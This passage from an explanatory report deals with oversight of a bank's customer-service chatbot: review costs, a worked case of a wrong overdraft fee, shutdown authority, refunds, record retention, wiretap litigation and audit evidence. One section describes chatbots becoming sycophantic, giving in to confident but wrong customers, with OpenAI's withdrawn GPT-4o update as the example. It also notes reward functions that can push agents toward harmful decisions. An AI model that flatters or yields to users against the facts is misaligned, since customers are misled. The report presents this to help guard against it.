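In a separate forecast from March, Gartner (2026) predicted that more than half of customer service organisations would double their technology spending by 2028 without a matching cut in staff. It warned that firms that reduce staff too quickly risk disruption and expensive reversals. A bank can lower that risk by keeping its service staff until it has several months of data on how many conversations the chatbot finishes and how many still need a person.

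### Who pays at a small firm

Small firms pay more for each conversation because some review work doesn't shrink with the number of customers. Suppose a credit union's chatbot has 10,000 conversations a month, a tenth of the example bank's volume, with the same breach rate and grader. The grader flags about 315 conversations. But the random sample has to be nearly as large as the bank's to estimate the breach rate as precisely, so reviewers still read about 2,000 other transcripts. Reviewing both groups takes 116 hours, nearly all of one reviewer's month, and costs $0.60 a conversation, compared with $0.18 at the bank.

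The difference is even greater for live takeovers. With about two escalations in the peak hour, one person on duty is busy only 28% of the time, but the credit union can't have less than one person on duty. Covering 12 hours a day takes three employees and costs $1.80 a conversation, compared with $0.78 at the example bank. Customers also wait longer, about three minutes on average, because nobody else can help when that person is busy. It would be cheaper for the chatbot to offer a call the next morning, except in emergencies. California's 15-minute standard doesn't cover small firms, so the credit union could do this.

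At a firm with 1,000 conversations a month, one person could read every transcript in 50 hours. Few firms of that size would hire a reviewer for this, so the work usually falls to the owner or to a compliance officer who already has a full-time job. At a compliance officer's rate, those hours cost about $3,700 a month, though the firm may not notice because the budget doesn't list them separately. Either other compliance work gets less attention, or nobody reads the transcripts and the chatbot's mistakes keep affecting customers until one of them complains.

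PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building transfers to a person into their AI products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes. This lowers a firm's software bill, but the firm still has to pay the person.

Small firms could save much more by sharing staff. Ten credit unions with 10,000 conversations each would need 30 people to run separate takeover desks, but only 13 to run one together. The shared staff would have to know ten sets of products and policies, which would slow them down and cause some mistakes. Each credit union would still be responsible for what the shared staff told its customers.

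## Recording reviews and correcting what they find

Suppose a reviewer at the example bank reads a randomly chosen transcript on 12 November and sees that the chatbot told a customer an overdraft costs $10. The fee schedule lists $30. The bank raised the fee on 1 October, so the chatbot may have been giving the old price for six weeks. A compliance officer confirms the breach the same morning.

Each overdraft costs the customer $20 more than the chatbot said, which is far below the $500 that the bank treats as serious. But many other customers have probably received the same answer, and more will receive it until someone stops the chatbot from giving it.

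### Stopping the wrong answer

The narrowest remedy is to block the topic. Software detects questions about overdrafts, for example, and replies with a fixed text that gives the correct fee and offers to connect the customer to a person. If the chatbot has been making mistakes when it acts on accounts, the bank can remove its permission to act but let it keep answering questions. As a last resort, the bank can switch the chatbot off.

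If the example bank shut its chatbot down completely during its peak hour, the 350 conversations would keep about 47 employees busy, but the bank has only five on duty for takeovers. Most customers would wait or give up, including some who needed help with a scam. A full shutdown makes sense if the chatbot is showing customers other people's data, or if nobody can tell how far a serious fault extends, but it would be excessive for one wrong fee.

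According to Almazora, FINRA's latest oversight report suggests that firms establish clear authority to shut down AI agents, but each firm has to decide who holds it. At the example bank, any reviewer on duty could block a topic, and the shift manager could remove permissions or switch the chatbot off. Neither should need approval from the team that runs the chatbot, which may have targets for how many conversations the chatbot handles. Restarting should take two people, one of them from compliance, because a mistaken restart repeats the breach, which is worse than losing a few hours of service to an unnecessary stop.

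It also helps to make one person responsible for each system. Saurack (2026), in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*, reports that the US bank BNY has 134 "digital employees", each with a human manager responsible for its training and quality control. A bank should also rehearse shutting the chatbot down. Otherwise, if a vendor runs the chatbot, the bank may discover during an emergency that it can only stop the system by filing a support request.

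### Finding and repaying customers

The quickest way to find the other customers is to search the log for conversations that used the same document as the answer. Suppose 1,200 conversations since 1 October used the old fee schedule. Reading them takes 60 hours and costs $3,000, and reviewers find that the chatbot gave the $10 figure in 840 of them, each with a different customer.

If the log didn't record sources, the bank would have to search for words such as "overdraft". It would then miss customers who asked what happens if they "go below zero", and perhaps everyone who wrote in Spanish. A search by source document can also miss cases, so reviewers should read a random sample of the overdraft conversations it left out. The bank should also check whether branch staff have been using the same outdated schedule.

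The bank then checks its payment records for the 840 customers. Suppose 310 of them later paid a total of 500 overdraft fees. Refunding the $20 difference on each fee would cost $10,000. If a $30 fee pushed an account below zero and triggered a second fee, the bank should refund the second one in full. It is fairer and simpler to pay all 310 customers, because the bank can't tell who would have overdrawn anyway. Asking them would cost about $2,100 in staff time, and nobody could check their answers.

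The other 530 customers also need a message, because they may still expect to pay $10. The message could read: "On 20 October our chatbot told you that an overdraft costs $10. That was wrong. The fee is $30, but we will charge you $10 until the end of this month."

Over six weeks, the bank's random sample of about 2,000 transcripts a month probably included about 17 of the 840 conversations, so reviewers must have approved the same wrong answer many times before one of them caught it. They may have had no fee schedule on screen, or only the old one.

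### Deciding whether to tell a regulator

US banks generally have no fixed deadline for reporting a misstated overdraft fee. Still, a bank would be wise to tell its examiners about an error that reached 840 customers before the examiners learn of it from complaints.

Brokers have a firmer rule, FINRA's Rule 4530, which requires them to report certain violations of financial laws or rules within 30 calendar days of when they concluded, or should have concluded, that they had committed one. The duty covers conduct with a widespread effect on customers, so it could apply to a chatbot that misstated a fund's charges to 840 investors. UK firms must tell the FCA about anything it would reasonably expect to be told, including significant breaches of its rules.

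Other deadlines apply if the chatbot reveals one customer's data to another. According to Saurack, the SEC's amended Regulation S-P requires firms such as brokers to notify customers within 30 days of discovering unauthorised access to their personal data, even if it happened at a vendor. Under the GDPR, a firm usually has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. The bank should record what it decides and why, because an examiner may ask about it a year later.

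### Fixing the cause

The log should show where the mistake came from.

| What the log shows | Likely cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| The source text said $10 and the chatbot repeated it | Source document | Replace the document and give each price an owner and an expiry date |
| The chatbot gave a price without looking one up | Instructions | Forbid prices that have no source |
| The source text said $30 but the chatbot wrote $10 | Model | Have software insert the figure, or change the model |
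| The chatbot stated the fee correctly but waived it without authority | Permitted actions | Remove that action from the chatbot's list |

The first row describes the overdraft case. Replacing the document takes minutes, but the bank also needs to find out why nobody removed the old one in October.

A log is more useful if it separates kinds of failure. When Airbnb's chatbot falls back on a cautious reply, its software records what triggered the reply. Zhao and colleagues explain that the record separates technical failures, such as a timeout, from cases where no permitted action fits the request, because different teams have to fix them.

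Before unblocking the topic, the bank should replay old conversations through the corrected chatbot. It can resend all 840 customers' questions and check that every reply says $30. If none is wrong, the rule of three puts the error rate for such questions below about 0.4%. The test should also include questions about other fees and the conversations behind earlier breaches, because a fix can cause new faults. In Airbnb's replay, for example, the redesigned chatbot attributed information to the wrong item of customer data 6.2% of the time, up from 0.1%, though some of these errors were only mismatched citations.

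A replay works best for one reply at a time. Once the corrected chatbot says $30 instead of $10, the customer's next recorded message may no longer make sense, so testing a whole conversation requires a simulated customer. The bank should keep the overdraft questions in its permanent set of tests. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests that firms test models before deployment and as they or their uses change.

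The bank can close the case once the refunds have reached customers, the replay has passed, and reviewers have found no wrong fees in the first 150 or so overdraft conversations after the restart.

### What the record must hold

All of this requires a detailed record. FINRA suggests storing prompts and outputs and tracking model versions, but a record of the review needs more. The table shows what the example bank would keep for the transcript that revealed the overdraft error.

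| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "What do you charge if I go overdrawn?", plus the standing instructions then in use |
| Reply | "An overdraft costs $10," plus any drafts that a filter or reviewer stopped |
| Model version | The model's exact name and release, and the date the bank began using it |
| Sources used | Fee schedule valid until 30 September |
| Flag | None, chosen at random |
| Reviewer's decision | Moderate breach, with the reviewer's name |
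| Reason | The fee schedule of 1 October gives $30 |
| Time | Reply sent 20 October, 14:06; review opened 12 November, 10:12, and closed 10:17 |

The reason should be a sentence that another person can check. "Incorrect information" would do little to help the employee who has to fix the document. The bank should also store the record so that nobody can change it, and add corrections as new entries.

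### How long to keep it

US brokers must keep both sides of a customer's conversation with a chatbot. The SEC's Rule 17a-4, quoted in Diamond and Sheridan's *AI Prompts and Responses*, covers communications that a broker sends or receives "relating to its business as such" and "any approvals thereof". If a reviewer approves a chatbot's message before it is sent, that approval is therefore part of the record. Brokers must keep most of these records for at least three years, according to Saurack. Investment advisers must keep required records for five years, the first two in a readily accessible office location, according to InvestmentNews' *AI gives reason for advisors to keep client records longer* (2026).

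No single US rule sets how long banks must keep chatbot transcripts. Regulation E and the rules on deposit account disclosures require banks to keep evidence of compliance for two years, and Regulation B requires 25 months for most consumer credit applications. One conversation can involve both a disputed payment and a loan, so sorting transcripts by rule can lead to mistakes. Keeping all transcripts for three years would be simpler and satisfy most of these rules. A lawsuit or investigation can require a bank to keep the relevant ones for longer.

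It is less clear which other AI records firms must keep. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reported in August that neither the SEC nor FINRA had set retention rules specific to AI. The uncertainty is mostly about employees' use of AI. In the law firm podcast *AI compliance*, Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) consider it hard to argue that a firm need not capture a customer's exchanges with its chatbot, but they find the case for capturing internal use much weaker.

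Diamond and Sheridan give arguments for and against treating AI prompts and replies as communications that firms must keep. A prompt may be like a search query or a spreadsheet command, neither of which firms usually keep as a communication. An employee's question about compliance procedures may also fall outside the firm's "business as such". On the other hand, prompts and replies look like messages, and regulators can use them to see how a firm reached a decision. The broker Arete recently failed to persuade a federal court that "business as such" was too vague to enforce and that some of its employees' texts fell outside it. Diamond and Sheridan think the SEC's current leadership is unlikely to seek large fines over AI records, but later leadership might.

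It is unclear whether a bank must keep the grader's verdicts on its chatbot's conversations, because nobody sends them to customers and they may not count as communications. But the verdicts are part of the evidence that the bank supervised its chatbot, and Saurack recommends preserving version and audit trails for any AI used in supervision. The bank should therefore keep the verdicts for conversations the grader cleared as well as those it flagged, so that it can later show why no person read a particular conversation.

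### Protecting what customers have written

Transcripts contain account numbers and details of illnesses, divorces and debts. InvestmentNews reports that some advisers now see old client records as useful material for AI, which gives firms a reason to keep transcripts longer than the law requires. A bank should have a specific purpose for keeping each kind of data, because anything it stores can leak.

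Reviewers should see only the conversations in their own queue and the account records needed to judge those conversations. A reviewer checking an overdraft fee doesn't need the customer's address or salary. The software should hide such details until the reviewer asks for them, and log each request so the bank can notice an employee looking up a neighbour.

The bank has to keep the original transcript intact for as long as the retention rules apply, but copies used for testing and training don't need to identify anyone. Software can replace each name and account number with a label, and use that label throughout so that the conversation still makes sense. It should leave fees and amounts in place, since these are often what the test is about. Removing names isn't always enough, because a customer who mentions being the only dentist in a small town is still identifiable. Someone should check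 a sample of the copies for such details before the bank uses them.

Saurack advises brokers to confirm that an AI vendor has agreed to provide the same safeguards and breach notices that the broker owes its customers, and not to train its models on those customers' data. In California, the promise not to train on customer data may also help in court.

### Lawsuits that treat chat monitoring as wiretapping

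California's Invasion of Privacy Act dates from 1967, when legislators were worried about tapped telephones, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026). Customers now use the Act to sue over chat and call software. The Act doesn't treat a party to a conversation as an eavesdropper, so a bank faces fairly low legal risk when its own employees read its chats. The lawsuits mainly concern vendors whose software reads or listens to the conversation. The Act also covers those who help an eavesdropper, so customers may sue the bank as well.

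Courts disagree about when a vendor counts as a third party. Some ask whether it used the conversation for its own purposes, while others ask only whether it was able to. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a case about an AI assistant that took a customer's call to Domino's Pizza, the court applied the second test and let the claims proceed (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025). *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) reports that another California court did the same in November 2025 in a case against Invoca, whose software analyses customers' calls. In August 2026 a federal judge also refused to dismiss wiretapping claims against the transcription company Otter.ai (Dinzeo, 2026, *AI changes the conversation around California’s wiretap law*). These rulings allow the cases to continue, but none found that a vendor had broken the law.

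Vendors have also won cases. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that a federal appeals court ruled against a customer who had used the shoe company Converse's chat feature, because the evidence showed at most that the chat vendor could read the messages, not that it had read them in transit. In January 2026 an Illinois court dismissed a claim under the federal wiretapping law because analysing calls was part of the defendant's ordinary business as a communications provider. That ordinary-business exception may not help a chatbot vendor that isn't a communications provider. Farley and Saladrigas expect plaintiffs in later lawsuits to favour states with laws like California's.

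Because of the "in transit" requirement, a vendor's software that analyses conversations as they happen probably carries more legal risk than software that reads stored transcripts the next day. This is a reason to choose and instruct vendors carefully, but not to give up live supervision, which may be the only way to stop a scam.

California's SB 690, signed on 30 September 2026, amends the Act to end private lawsuits that treat website and app software as a "pen register", a device that records whom someone contacts but not what they say. The change reaches back two years, according to WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026). Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA “Pen Register” Suits* (2026) reports that the law should take effect on 1 January 2027 and leaves the wiretapping and recording sections, which are more relevant to chatbots, unchanged. An earlier version would also have exempted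 technology used for a commercial purpose from those sections, but a committee narrowed the bill in July. Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026) report in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* that the governor's signing letter called on legislators to revisit other parts of the Act, and interpret this as a reference to wiretapping.

The Act allows damages of $5,000 per violation without proof of loss. If 10,000 of the example bank's monthly conversations were with Californians and a court counted each as a violation, one month's claims would total $50 million. A court might never award that much, but the possibility pressures firms to settle.

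A clear notice is the best protection. Farley and Saladrigas warn that a standard line such as "this call may be recorded" may not be enough if a vendor is analysing the conversation live. The notice must also come before recording starts, because a federal appeals court held in 2022 that customers' later agreement to a privacy policy did not excuse earlier recording. Before the first message, the bank could say: "You are chatting with an AI assistant supplied by [vendor]. The bank and [vendor] record and analyse this chat as it happens, and our staff may read it." The customer should have to agree before typing anything, and should have another way to reach the bank.

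### Using corrections to improve the chatbot

Most corrections belong in the chatbot's documents or instructions, where the bank can see exactly what it has changed. Training the model is harder to undo, but it can help with faults that no single document causes, such as often sounding too certain about refunds.

One method, preference optimisation, uses pairs of replies to the same message. When a reviewer edits a draft, the original becomes the worse reply and the edited version the better one. Training then shifts the model towards replies like the better one and away from replies like the worse one. Airbnb used this method to align its models with company policy, and also switched to hosting the models itself. With both changes, its correctness score rose from 82.5% to 93%.

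A model trained on reviewers' choices between draft replies also learns from their bad choices. Suppose a customer insists that an overdraft costs $10 because a friend paid that last week. One draft reads, "You're right, and I'm sorry for the confusion!" The other reads, "I understand why you expected $10, but the fee is now $30." A reviewer who is hurrying or judging tone may prefer the first. After enough choices like that, the chatbot will tend to give in when customers push back.

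Customer ratings can have the same effect. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. FINRA warns more broadly that a poorly designed reward function, the rule that scores a model's behaviour in training, could lead an AI agent to make decisions that harm investors.

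The bank can reduce this risk by judging accuracy before tone. Reviewers use the scoring sheet to check both replies against the records and discard any reply that contains a breach. They compare tone only if both pass. A draft that a reviewer sent without editing shouldn't count as a good example until someone else has checked it. After training, the bank should test the chatbot on conversations in which the customer is confident and wrong, and measure how often it wrongly agrees. These conversations must not come from the training material.

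### Evidence an auditor should ask for

An auditor should look for evidence that would be different if reviewers weren't paying attention. A written policy and a long list of approvals prove little, because a bank can produce both without anyone reading carefully.

| Evidence | Oversight that works | A formality |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each review | Longer for long or risky conversations | A few seconds for nearly all of them |
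| Reviewers' decisions | Some corrections, with specific reasons | Approvals only, or the same reason every time |
| Planted test breaches | A known catch rate, and action when it falls | No tests, or results that nobody used |
| Changes after a finding | Corrected documents, new tests, refunds | Findings with no follow-up |
| Power to stop the chatbot | Real stops or timed rehearsals | Staff on duty who don't know how |
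| A conversation from last year | The bank can produce its sources and model version | Only the messages survive |

An auditor can use simple arithmetic to detect reviews that are only a formality. A reviewer who has 120 hours a month and clears 6,000 transcripts in that time spends at most 72 seconds on each, on average, but a proper reading takes three minutes. Reports of no breaches can also be a warning sign. If reviewers read 5,000 randomly chosen conversations and caught 85% of serious breaches, we would expect them to find eight or nine at the example bank's breach rate. The chance of their finding none is about one in 5,000. The chatbot may be better than the bank assumed, but the auditor should first consider whether the reviewers actually read the conversations.

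The auditor should then reread some of the transcripts that reviewers cleared, without seeing their decisions, and trace at least one breach from start to finish. In the overdraft case, the auditor would ask who blocked the topic and when, and check the accounts of ten of the 310 customers for the refunds. The auditor should also request the other transcripts in the random sample that contained the $10 answer, and ask the bank why reviewers passed them.
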